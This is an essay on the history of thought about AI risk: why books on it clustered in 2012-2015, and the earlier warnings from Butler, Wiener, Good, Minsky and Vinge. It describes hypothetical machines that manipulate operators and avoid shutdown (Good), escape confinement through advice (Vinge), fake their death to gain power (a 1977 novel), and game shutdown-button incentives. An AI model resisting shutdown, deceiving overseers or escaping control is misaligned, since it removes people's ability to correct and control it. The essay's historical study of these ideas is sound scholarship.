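# Why the first books on AI risk appeared when they did: how academic attention to AI safety grew

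## The first books and the question of their timing

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) causes harm on a large scale. One form of it, which has its own literature, is that machines far more capable than people might act against human interests and nobody might be able to stop them. The British mathematician I. J. Good had published the core of the argument for this risk by 1965. Books mainly about this danger came much later, with eight appearing between October 2012 and December 2015. Both the long delay and the clustering need explaining, and they may have different causes.

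### The basic terms

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Müller (2016) quotes this definition in *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* and calls it tentative. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a less extreme idea, meaning AI with broad ability across tasks rather than a system built for one. *Kirkus Reviews* (2013) explained the difference to lay readers using the programs of the day, which could play chess or compete on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but were too specialised to count as AGI. A machine that could learn, and rewrite its own programs to learn better, would qualify as AGI and might then keep improving without human help until it became superintelligent. Good called this runaway improvement an intelligence explosion. "Singularity" is a looser term for a supposed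 point after which technological change becomes too fast or strange to predict. Müller thought the term "pretty much discredited in academic circles", but three of the eight books use it in their titles.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm worldwide, whether or not it threatens extinction. The case for studying AI risk early depends largely on the size of the stakes. Müller gives the example of a traveller who learns that the plane at the gate has a 3 per cent chance of crashing. The traveller would not board, and by the same reasoning a fairly small chance of extinction is reason enough for research. The comparison is only as good as the grounds for the 3 per cent figure, and Müller himself wondered whether rigorous work was possible yet on something people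 knew so little about.

AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing harm, from everyday failures to loss of human control. Alignment is the part of it concerned with making a system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, used the word in a 2014 research agenda. According to a passage quoted in the forum post *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, reliable designs bring benefits only if they are "aligned with human interests". Alignment is difficult because an instruction seldom contains everything the person giving it wants. *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, Brundage's review of Bostrom's book, repeats an example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, in which a machine ordered to keep people "safe and happy" seals them in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

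Some of the people working on AI risk insisted that their project was different from machine ethics, the study of how to make machines act on moral principles, though the two sound similar. Yampolskiy's *Artificial Superintelligence* (2016) has a closing section headed "Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach". He wanted safety engineering instead, in which researchers treat an advanced AI as a hazard and study how to confine it.

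### Which books belong to the first wave

A book belongs to the first wave if it appeared in this period and its main subject is risk from advanced AI. All eight books meet this definition, though some only barely.

Their authors had varied backgrounds. Miller (2012), an economist, wrote *Singularity Rising* for a general audience. James Barrat, who wrote *Our Final Invention*, the book Kirkus reviewed, makes documentary films. Armstrong (2014), a mathematician at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote *Smarter Than Us*, an e-book that MIRI commissioned and published. Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Roman Yampolskiy taught computer science at the University of Louisville, and Shanahan (2015), who wrote *The Technological Singularity*, was professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London. The other two books, Müller's and *Singularity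 Hypotheses* by Eden, Moor, Søraker and colleagues (2012), are edited volumes, with chapters by different authors.

| First on sale | Title | Author or editor | Is AI risk the main subject? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2012 | *Singularity Rising* | Miller | Borderline: risks and rewards together |
| 3 April 2013 (copyright 2012) | *Singularity Hypotheses* | Eden and colleagues | Borderline: one part in four |
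| 1 October 2013 | *Our Final Invention* | Barrat | Yes |
| 2014 (no day given) | *Smarter Than Us* | Armstrong | Yes |
| 3 July 2014 | *Superintelligence* | Bostrom | Yes |
| 19 June 2015 (copyright 2016) | *Artificial Superintelligence* | Yampolskiy | Yes |
| 7 August 2015 | *The Technological Singularity* | Shanahan | Borderline: a general introduction |
| 10 December 2015 (copyright 2016) | *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* | Müller | Yes |

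The copyright year is misleading for three of these books. Springer dates *Singularity Hypotheses* to 2012 but released the e-book on 3 April 2013 and the hardback ten days later. Booksellers had *Artificial Superintelligence* from 19 June 2015, and reviews from that September confirm that people were reading it well before 2016. The publisher announced Müller's *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* for 9 December 2015, and one bookshop dates the hardback a day later. *Superintelligence* has two dates because Bostrom's US publisher released it later, on 3 September 2014. The books usually dated "2012 to 2016" therefore appeared within a little over three years.

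*Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited for Oxford University Press in 2008, is the clearest exclusion because it is a general book on catastrophe, with a chapter on AI alongside chapters on pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids. Still, it shows that a major university press would publish the argument about AI risk four years before the wave of books on AI risk began.

*Singularity Hypotheses* is harder to classify, because only one of its four parts is headed "Concerns About Artificial Superintelligence"; the others cover the arrival of superintelligent machines, superintelligent "posthumans" and the case for scepticism. Müller evidently did not count it as a book on AI risk, because he called his own collection the first edited volume on the subject. Brundage did, listing it with Barrat's book and some conference papers as the main places where long-term AI risk was discussed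 before 2014. Miller's and Shanahan's books are also borderline. Miller's endorsers praised him for covering both "risks and rewards", and Imperial College London's *Professor of Cognitive Robotics, Murray Shanahan has recently published a new book* describes an introduction to the singularity for a broad audience. A strict reader could exclude all three books. That would leave five published between October 2013 and December 2015, an even tighter cluster, so the puzzle of their timing does not depend on including the borderline cases.

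A book from fifteen years earlier is a worse problem for the rule. On 6 March 1997 the London publisher Century released *March of the Machines: Why the New Race of Robots Will Rule the World* by Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading. Warwick (1997) argued that robots would become far more intelligent than people, asked whether people would then be at their mercy, and proposed an anti-proliferation treaty to prevent it. In a newspaper article the next day, *Come in humans, your time is up*, he told academics that the human reign would end before long. Much of the book concerns Warwick's own robots, but its subject is clearly AI risk. The book was also well publicised. *In the Mind of the Machine*, a review of the revised edition by Andrew (1999), mentions heavy coverage in the press and on the BBC, and the University of Illinois Press reissued the book in paperback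 in 2004 as "dystopian warnings about machine threats".

Warwick's 1997 book is not on the list because it falls outside the period, which was chosen because it contains a cluster of books on AI risk. This is a slightly awkward way to select them, and it makes "the first books" shorthand. The question is why several authors in several disciplines wrote such books within three years, when Warwick's well-publicised book had led to no comparable run.

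The period's end date is also partly a matter of convenience. Books on the subject kept coming, among them *Human Compatible* by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* discussed in January 2020. But later writers could take an existing literature for granted, which writers in 2012 mostly could not do.

### A question on LessWrong

In *Did AI pioneers not worry much about AI risks*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, the user lisperati remarked on how little the AI pioneers of the 1940s to the 1980s seemed to care about the dangers of AI. He saw no obvious reason why nobody had written a book like *Superintelligence* in the 1950s. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the forum, dates the post to 9 February 2020.

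He suggested three answers. Perhaps the pioneers did care about AI risk and published a good deal about it, and he did not know the history well enough. Perhaps they knew that powerful AI was a very long way off, despite their optimistic public statements. Or perhaps AI risk is so counter-intuitive that understanding it took another sixty years of thought.

The absence of books on AI risk in the 1950s is in some ways easy to explain. The proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, the usual starting point for AI as a field, dates from 1955, and a new field with hardly any working programs was unlikely to produce books about how its success could be catastrophic. The period from 1965 to 2012 is more puzzling. In those years the argument was already in print, the field had university departments and conferences, and researchers went through more than one period of high confidence.

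### Explanations to be tested

The three answers all concern what the pioneers knew or believed. At least four more concern a would-be author's circumstances: there was no community to write in, no respectable academic home, no way to publish, or no visible progress in AI to make the subject seem worth a book. These explanations can all be true at once. Dates alone are a poor guide to which ones mattered, since a community, institutes and progress in AI could all have been growing in the same years. Cases where one condition held without the others are more useful.

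If the pioneers did care about the problem, they should have left sustained work on it, such as a book or a series of papers in which one of them pursued it and others replied. Finding only scattered remarks would be evidence that they did not care. Commenters on LessWrong quickly named Alan Turing, Good, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky, and cited a passage in which Turing expected machines to take control at some stage. But the commenter who listed these men did not know whether they had studied the problem in depth or only mentioned it in a speech, and suggested that a book by Wiener might go deeper without having read it. Even if sustained work does turn up, its existence would not explain why later researchers did not build on it.

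If earlier researchers wrote nothing about danger because they privately doubted AI would arrive soon, those doubts should show in letters, in cautious technical papers, or in forecasts that gave longer timelines when no funder was listening. Sincere short forecasts from people who were silent about danger would be evidence against this explanation. Muehlhauser (2016) provides relevant material in a review of past forecasts and the field's periods of optimism and pessimism, written for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. The explanation is complicated by the fact that the first wave of writers on AI risk also thought superintelligence was probably decades away. Müller cites a survey in which technical experts put the odds of high-level machine intelligence above even only by 2050, and the publisher's description of Yampolskiy's book mentions guesses of 20 to 200 years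 for human-level AI. Brundage took one of Bostrom's key points to be that safety research was worth doing now even so. Expecting AI to be distant would therefore explain the earlier silence only if researchers also thought the danger could wait.

The explanation that the first books required sixty years of thought depends on whether the argument of 2014 contains steps that a book needed and that nobody had in 1965. Brundage singles out two candidates. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with quite different final goals would want many of the same means, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. The explanation is stronger if these were late discoveries, and weaker if Good's 58-page paper of 1965 already contained enough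 for a book.

One reply on LessWrong proposed Moravec's paradox as an explanation for the delay. The paradox is that what people do without effort is often the hardest thing to program. People understand effortlessly what an order means, so early researchers, who pictured a machine taking orders like a human assistant, would not have seen this as a problem. Another commenter pointed out that before computer networks, pulling the plug must have seemed an adequate remedy. Early discussions of both points would be useful evidence, especially any in which a writer stopped worrying after considering the off switch.

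If books on AI risk had to wait for a community, we would expect contact between their authors, and the list shows some. MIRI commissioned Armstrong's book. Muehlhauser, who then ran the same institute under its older name, the Singularity Institute, endorsed Miller's. Müller's volume has chapters by both Armstrong and Yampolskiy. If earlier writers lacked such ties and gave up, or never started, that would be good evidence for this explanation. Warwick looks like a counterexample, since he had his own robotics group and apparently didn't need a movement. He may still fit a weaker version, in which a community is needed for a run of books but not for a single one.

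Respectability is difficult to measure, and people's recollections of it are partial. Rejected papers, discouraged students, damaged careers, and books published soon after new university posts would all support the idea that the subject had lacked an academic home. Marcus Hutter, a professor at the Australian National University, wrote in March 2013 that the singularity had "finally" become an acceptable topic, but this was in an endorsement for *Singularity Hypotheses*, and endorsements are normally enthusiastic. The memoir *Diary of a Doomer*, however, says that when Russell began to speak out, most AI researchers "just did not want to hear about it". If that is accurate, the books came out without the AI field's approval, and any respectability that mattered must have come from another discipline.

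The publishing explanation needs evidence of rejected proposals, or of first-wave books that came out through channels closed to earlier writers. Armstrong's book is the obvious candidate for the second, since a nonprofit released it as an e-book and let buyers choose the price, suggesting $2.99. Müller reports that his publishers proposed a book after the journal issue it was based on had drawn about 20,000 downloads in a year, which looks more like publishers responding to readers' interest than removing a barrier. Trade publishing was also open to at least one earlier writer, as Warwick had a trade publisher in 1997.

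Progress in AI is probably the explanation that first occurs to most people now. If it is right, authors began writing in response to particular results, and warnings became more common when the field was doing well and less common when it was not. Earlier booms that produced no such books would count against it, as would manuscripts older than the results that supposedly prompted them, so testing it requires the dates of writing rather than publication. *Diary of a Doomer* recalls that AI seemed "a giant mystery" to its author as a student, unlikely to arrive in his lifetime, and that machine learning turned out to be glorified statistics. That is one person's memory, but for this explanation to hold, many people must have thought the same way before 2012. Müller held that the discussion did not depend on AI being on a successful path, though it became more urgent if it was.

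In the LessWrong thread, a commenter called Dagon guessed that the percentage of AI writing devoted to risk had always been about the same, and that there was simply a thousand times more writing on AI by 2020. If so, the field's growth would be enough to explain a handful of books on risk, and most of the other explanations would be unnecessary. Dagon gave no figures to support the guess. Counting risk publications as a share of all AI publications would settle the question, and a jump in that share around 2012 would mean that growth was not the only cause.

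## Warnings from 1863 to 1993, and why no field followed

The LessWrong commenters who named Turing, Good and Wiener did not know whether these men had studied the danger in depth or only mentioned it. Turing only mentioned it, but Wiener and Good came back to it over many years, and others wrote about it before and after them. In 2012 Muehlhauser compiled a timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, which runs from a letter of 1863 to an essay of 1993 and includes novels and plays alongside scholarly work. He concluded that the ideas had grown gradually as they passed from person to person, rather than coming to a few great men all at once. The ideas clearly did grow, but scholars passed them to one another less than his conclusion suggests.

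### From Butler to Wiener

Samuel Butler, later known as a novelist, was farming sheep in New Zealand when he wrote *Darwin Among the Machines* in 1863. He argued that people were constantly giving machines more power and ability to regulate themselves, and that self-regulation would eventually do for machines what intellect had done for people. Machines would then be the dominant kind of being, and people would be to them what horses and dogs are to people (summarised in Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom*). Butler proposed destroying every machine, though it is hard to tell how serious he was. He contributed the idea that people could build their own successors without intending to, through one useful improvement after another, but he did not explain how a machine might think.

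Electronic computers existed by 1951, and Turing believed they could learn. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip people's "feeble powers". At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", much as Butler had described. The speed was new, because Butler had expected this to take ages. But Turing gave the matter only a few sentences and did not explain why machines would take control instead of continuing to obey.

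Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) opens by disputing the common belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it, so people can always step in and change its course. His counterexample was a checkers (draughts) program that IBM had developed. The program used the record of past games to adjust how much weight it gave to each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

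Wiener thought such a program was already partly outside its programmer's control, because the programmer no longer understood many of the steps behind its decisions. Speed made this worse. A machine could finish its task long before people understood what it was doing, and they might realize too late that they should have turned it off.

The most original part of the article is about the purposes people give machines. Wiener noticed that magic in stories grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after factory machinery kills his son. Wiener's own examples were a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody will buy, and a military machine trained on war games, which wins on points even though the nation does not survive. If people cannot intervene once a machine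 has started, he wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The machines in his examples do what they were told to do, so the danger does not depend on machines having wills of their own. Giving machines the purposes we really want is the central problem of alignment, and Wiener described it in *Science*, one of the most widely read scientific journals.

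He also compared machines to slaves. Owners want a slave to be intelligent and subservient, but complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, and Wiener supposed that clever Greek slaves had often dominated their Roman masters. The comparison fits badly with the bottle factory, because a slave has interests of his own from the start and the factory has only the purpose its owner gave it. Wiener did not separate the two cases, which made it easier for critics to answer one and ignore the other.

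### Good's intelligence explosion

Wiener's article contains little about how machines might become far more capable than people. Good, a mathematician and statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied a mechanism. John von Neumann had come close to it in lectures in 1949, when he suggested that machines below a certain level of complexity can produce only simpler machines, but that machines above this level might produce more and more complex ones in a process that could become "explosive". Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, used the same word for what would happen once people had a good enough machine design a better one. He thought the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

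In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described how people might build a machine that could design its own successor. He thought the main problem was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times more, but one with the potential of the baby Newton would cost only slightly more again. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design something larger and more economical. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

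The version that later writers quote is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the long paper that Good published in 1965. With its implicit steps filled in, the argument is:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
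4. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. This is the intelligence explosion.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good knew that defining such a machine did not show that anyone could build one, and he spent much of the paper on how it might be done. But even if someone built one, the argument would still have gaps. Good compared the machine with any one person, whereas computers are designed by large teams, using tools and knowledge that no single member could reproduce. A machine could be cleverer than each engineer at IBM and still be a worse designer than the company as a whole. Good had partly answered this in his 1962 essay, which pointed out that machines could exchange information much faster than a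 committee can talk, and so could act as a single machine.

An explosion also requires that improvements keep coming and do not shrink too quickly. Suppose the first redesign makes a machine 50 per cent more able, the next adds 25 per cent, and each later one adds half the percentage of the one before. The redesigning never stops, but ability levels off at about 2.4 times where it started. Good considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling and thought it probably did not. He also mentioned in a note that a brain above a certain size, real or artificial, might have insuperable problems of organisation. The editor of the 1962 collection added that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress on them. Nobody could settle these questions in the 1960s, so "unquestionably", which Good used of the explosion in both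 1962 and 1965, was too strong.

Good noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design a better machine to replace it. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for instance by becoming larger. He treated its reluctance as an obstacle to progress and did not ask what else a selfish machine might do.

Most of the danger is in the proviso about docility. Good hoped that people would learn how to control the machine by asking it, but this only works if the machine already answers truthfully. If it doesn't, its advice about control is useless, and people may not be clever enough to notice. The 1965 paper barely discusses this and is not, on the whole, a warning. As flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* highlights, Good claims in its opening line that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. According to Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, Good wrote in 1998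 that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

### The power switch and the proposed association

Good gave the danger more attention five years later. *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) covered the history of computers, which it sorted into thirteen generations, five of them still to come, and listed many possible applications. It also returned to the ultraintelligent machine. Good argued that even if the chance of getting one soon was small, the repercussions, for better or worse, would be so enormous that it was not too early to think about it. Müller made much the same case for early research more than forty years later, with his example of the plane that might crash.

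Some people had told Good that the answer was to be ready to switch off the machine's power supply. He replied with a story, which *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes at length. At the start, the machine has no physical power and only gives advice, which people have reason to take because it is usually sound. It could recommend who should operate it and that they be paid well. It could choose older men, who would not be worried about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if ridicule failed, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people would have to watch the "motivation" of machines, as they do with politicians.

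He also considered what would be lost if machines replaced people altogether. If machines cannot be conscious, a society of machines might be complex and interesting, but it would contain no one who could take an interest in it. Good was less troubled by this "zombie world" than most later writers on AI risk would have been. He gave it a value of zero, and put the many human societies in which most people had lived in misery below zero.

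Good raised the subject mainly because he hoped that people would have "thoroughly discussed" the implications and the safeguards by 1980, and he called for an association to consider it. Nobody seems to have started one. The closest equivalent, the Singularity Institute, dates from 2000. Good's paper appeared in the first volume of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*, where few computer scientists would have come across it. Apparently no article cited it for its discussion of machine superintelligence until 2012.

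### Lukasiewicz, Moravec and Vinge

The 1965 paper had more readers. Julius Lukasiewicz drew on it in *The Ignorance Explosion* (1974), repeating Good's idea that human survival might depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He added that the machine might instead take over and make people redundant. He also made his own argument that merely intelligent people can hardly expect to predict what such a machine would do. That unpredictability is a reason for caution, but it is also a reason not to bother with detailed research, and Lukasiewicz did not follow his argument with any.

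In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued instead that machines only as clever as people would already have enormous advantages wherever the two competed, so they threatened human existence even without an intelligence explosion. He still wanted to develop them quickly, because he thought a deadly virus, an asteroid or some other disaster would arrive sooner or later, and a larger and more capable culture would have a better chance of surviving it. Moravec was weighing one existential risk against others, as later writers would. The weak point in his argument is that intelligent machines might preserve a culture through an asteroid strike without preserving any people.

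Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, brought these lines of thought together in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) notes that he relied heavily on Good's intelligence explosion but went further into its consequences, including the "physical extinction of the human race". He also argued that nobody could keep a superintelligent machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house, with limited contact with masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the masters. Over several years, he argued, the prisoner could surely devise helpful advice that would also lead to an escape. Good's machine had escaped by giving advice too, so Vinge's main addition here was the speed. His essay popularised the word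 "singularity" and so gave the subject a name, but the name did little to help the subject in universities.

### How contemporaries answered

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program that Wiener used as evidence, replied to him in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In the passage that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces, he stated that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Malfunctions aside, he wrote, "nothing comes out which has not been put in", which was the belief Wiener had set out to refute. Any intentions a machine seems to have, he argued, are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified. In Samuel's view, anyone who disagreed had to believe in magic or regard human will as an illusion.

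This is a reasonable reply to the comparison with slaves, but it does not address the example of the bottle factory, which has no will and ruins its owner by carrying out his instructions. The remark about subsidiary intentions even supports Wiener's case, because he worried about what might follow from an instruction that nobody had thought through.

Two years later Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told an audience of social scientists that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He gave his reasons more fully in *Fortune* magazine, where Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, reports that Samuel expected programs to modify their own rules and to instruct one machine to design and build a more powerful one. Samuel thus granted much of Good's argument, but he insisted that machines could do none of this until people had shown them how, which would require people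 to understand much more themselves, so people would remain in control. He admitted one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently, and guessed that the chance of building it was about the same as that of every American having a coronary on the same night.

Samuel thought people had to understand intelligence in order to build it, and Good disagreed. In 1962 Good mentioned training a partly random network by reward and punishment, as one trains a baby, and he expected such machines to make judgements whose logic their designers did not fully understand. Modern machine learning has supported Good on this point, but by 1964 Samuel, unlike Good, had built a learning program, so readers would understandably have trusted Samuel.

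Samuel had not changed his mind by 1981. In comments on Wiener's *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) accused him of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", and regretted that Wiener had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified". In his covering letter, Samuel admitted that it was difficult to write a satisfactory review of someone he disagreed with so much. Computers had done little of what Wiener feared by then, but they were a weak test of his fears, which were about machines faster and more capable than those of his day.

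Some AI researchers apparently held views much closer to Good's than to Samuel's. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a report for *Life* magazine, has Marvin Minsky of MIT predicting that a machine with average human intelligence would exist in three to eight years and would then educate itself to genius level within months. Minsky reportedly added that the spiral of machines designing better machines might get out of control, and that if people were lucky the machines "might decide to keep us as pets". Darrach asked why nobody would just unplug such a system. Minsky answered that switching off a computer that ran the economy or defended the country would be like cutting off the country's food supply, and that the Russians, only three years behind, would have the Americans at their mercy. This objection to relying on the power switch is better than Good's in one respect,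 because it does not require the machine to scheme. The quotations may be unreliable, since Darrach wrote excitably and Minsky later maintained that he had been misquoted. If they are even roughly right, however, one of the most influential people in AI had thought about loss of control by 1970 and did not make it a research topic.

The press covered Wiener's warnings. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, which has little sympathy for warnings about AI, reproduces clippings about his lecture and article. One headline was "Machines That Think Held Evil". Another newspaper reported that, according to IBM experts, electronic brains did not threaten to take over the world. Journalists presented Wiener as a better-qualified Samuel Butler and then looked for someone to disagree with him, which publicized the dispute without advancing it.

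In 1949 *The New York Times* asked Wiener for an article on the machine age, and he warned that machines would do what people asked and not what they ought to ask. The editor rejected two drafts but wanted to combine the best parts of them, which Wiener declined to do because of the practical difficulty. The episode is therefore not evidence that publishers kept such ideas out of print, and Wiener had no trouble publishing books. *God & Golem, Inc.*, his short book on cybernetics and religion, came out in 1964, discussed learning machines and the dangers of literal obedience, and won a National Book Award. It is probably the nearest thing to a book on AI risk from this period, although that is only one of its themes.

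### Why no field followed

By 1970 the warning had appeared in *Science*, in a computing annual, on the BBC and in mass-circulation magazines, but it was nobody's job to pursue it. Turing died in 1954 and Wiener in 1964. When the 1965 paper came out, Good held research positions at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, and he was known mainly for statistics. Ultraintelligent machines were a sideline for him and for everyone else who wrote about them.

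Good published his four main discussions of the subject in an IBM research report, a popular collection of scientists' speculations, *Advances in Computers* and an environmental journal. The popular collection put his essay under "Sociology, Economics, Operational Research and Games". Someone who wanted to reply to Good had no obvious journal to write for, and a student who wanted to work on the problem had no obvious supervisor. No university seems to have created a post in the subject before 1993, and no funder seems to have supported it. Academic arguments normally improve because other people have a professional reason to find fault with them. Samuel did find fault with Wiener's argument, but when he returned to it 21 years later, he still had no literature to cite on either side.

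Science fiction, meanwhile, offered many such warnings. *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, a survey from Ithaca College, treats the domination of people by machines as an early theme and traces it to Butler's *Erewhon* (1872). The robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921) destroy nearly the whole human race. In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), machines directed to serve people and guard them from harm interfere with every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists. In D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), an arms race between the superpowers produces a computer that improves itself and takes control of the planet. Good remarked in 1965 that it was curious how seldom anyone made his point outside science fiction, and that it was sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously.

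Fiction kept the ideas in circulation but also made them easy to dismiss. Burck began his *Fortune* article with Frankenstein, the sorcerer's apprentice and the androids of "bombastic" science-fiction magazines, presenting the fear of intelligent machines as a very old superstition. This attitude was still around decades later. Burden et al. report that the astronomer Martin Rees, who was worried enough about other technologies to write *Our Final Century*, placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at or beyond the "visionary fringe". Scholars plausibly avoided the subject because it sounded like fiction, but direct evidence, such as someone recalling that they had dropped it for this reason, is much harder to find.

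The silence persisted even though computers had critics. In 1962, David Johnson and Arthur Kobler warned in *Science* that people were letting computers make decisions that called for human values. Their example was a computer that plots the route of a new highway without accounting for how ugly the result will be. They also feared that military systems would react too quickly for the people nominally in charge.

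Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made the best-known criticism of this kind in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist mainly by turning the user's statements into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it, and that some psychiatrists thought such programs could treat patients. He argued that people should not give computers jobs such as judging and counselling, even if computers can do them, because these jobs require an understanding that comes from living a human life. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, replied with a review called "An Unreasonable Book".

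A critic inside the field could thus find a publisher, readers and eminent opponents, so a general intolerance of criticism probably doesn't explain the absence of books on AI risk. But unlike Good, who worried about machines becoming too capable, Weizenbaum worried that people would trust machines that understood too little. Someone who thought AI researchers exaggerated what their machines could do had little reason to write about superintelligence. Most of the researchers who did expect very capable machines were enthusiasts busy trying to build them, which left few people who both expected such machines and wanted to spend a career on their dangers.

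### What was available by 1970, and what was missing

These warnings count against the theory that the first books needed sixty years of thought. By 1970 a reader of Wiener and Good had a mechanism by which machines could surpass people, a reason why obedient machines could still be dangerous, and a reply to the suggestion that someone could pull the plug. That reply did not depend on the arrival of computer networks, contrary to what one LessWrong commenter supposed. Wiener's discussion of genies and monkey's paws also weakens the suggestion that early researchers overlooked the danger of literal obedience because they pictured machines taking orders like human assistants. Many may have done so, but Wiener had published the correction in a journal they read.

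The evidence also counts against the idea that the pioneers stayed silent because they privately expected AI to be very distant. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine within 16 years and warned about it. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, still stood by his prediction that a computer would be chess champion by 1967 when Burck wrote about him. The danger he raised with Darrach in 1970 was that the work ethic might crumble and leave masses of people with "the diseases of leisure". Two men are a small sample, but a long forecast doesn't explain what either of them wrote or failed to write.

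Several important steps were still missing. Good's machine manipulates its operators to avoid being switched off, but he did not explain why it would do this. In the 2000s, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to protect itself, because it cannot achieve the goal if it no longer exists. Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis. Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) had already depicted a program that acquires resources, protects itself, and fakes its own death so that it can gain power in secret. But because the novel gave no argument for why a program would behave this way, a reader could put the behaviour down to the demands of the story.

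No one had clearly stated the orthogonality thesis either. Good came close when he insisted on watching a machine's motivation, but in 1982 he suggested that people might build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve philosophical problems, including ethical ones. This again relied on the proviso that the machine be docile, because a machine might work out the correct ethical theory and have no inclination to act on it.

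Good wanted machines to have "the aim of serving human beings", but Williamson had shown in 1947 how badly that aim could turn out. Nobody had yet tried to describe a better aim in any detail, or to explain how to put it into a machine.

These steps probably did not have to wait until the 2000s. They did not depend on faster computers or new experiments, and a philosopher with Good's papers and a few free years could probably have worked out most of them in the 1970s. The lack of a field may have kept people from taking these steps, rather than the missing steps keeping a field from forming. Mathematical treatment took longer still. Burden et al. describe later work by Nate Soares and colleagues on a machine with a shutdown button. A machine that assigns too little value to being shut down will resist it, and one that assigns too much will try to get people to press the button. If its designers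 make it exactly indifferent, it has an incentive to take large risks and to force a shutdown whenever the outcome is anything but the best. Good had seen in 1970 that the power switch was a problem, but he had no way of asking what a machine would have to value to leave the switch alone.

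## What was borrowed from earlier debates about dangerous technology

Nobody founded the association that Good asked for in 1970, but physicists had been organising over nuclear weapons since 1945, and biologists were about to do the same over genetic engineering. Writers on AI risk later drew on both debates, on a third about nanotechnology, and on a few books about human extinction. Citations and people who took part in both debates are better evidence of borrowing than resemblances, which are easy to find and prove little.

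### Nuclear weapons

The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, had to consider whether an explosion might accidentally destroy the world. It might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, and the energy released might heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction across the planet. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

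To find out whether such a fire could spread, the physicists compared how fast burning air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy as radiation. If it lost energy faster, the fire would go out. Wherever they were unsure of the physics, they chose the most dangerous assumption, for instance that nitrogen nuclei would react every time they collided, and the losses were still larger. Three project scientists wrote up the calculation in 1946, a year after the first test. They noted that the margin of safety shrank at very high temperatures, though only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could produce these. They also called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and the experimental evidence was poor.

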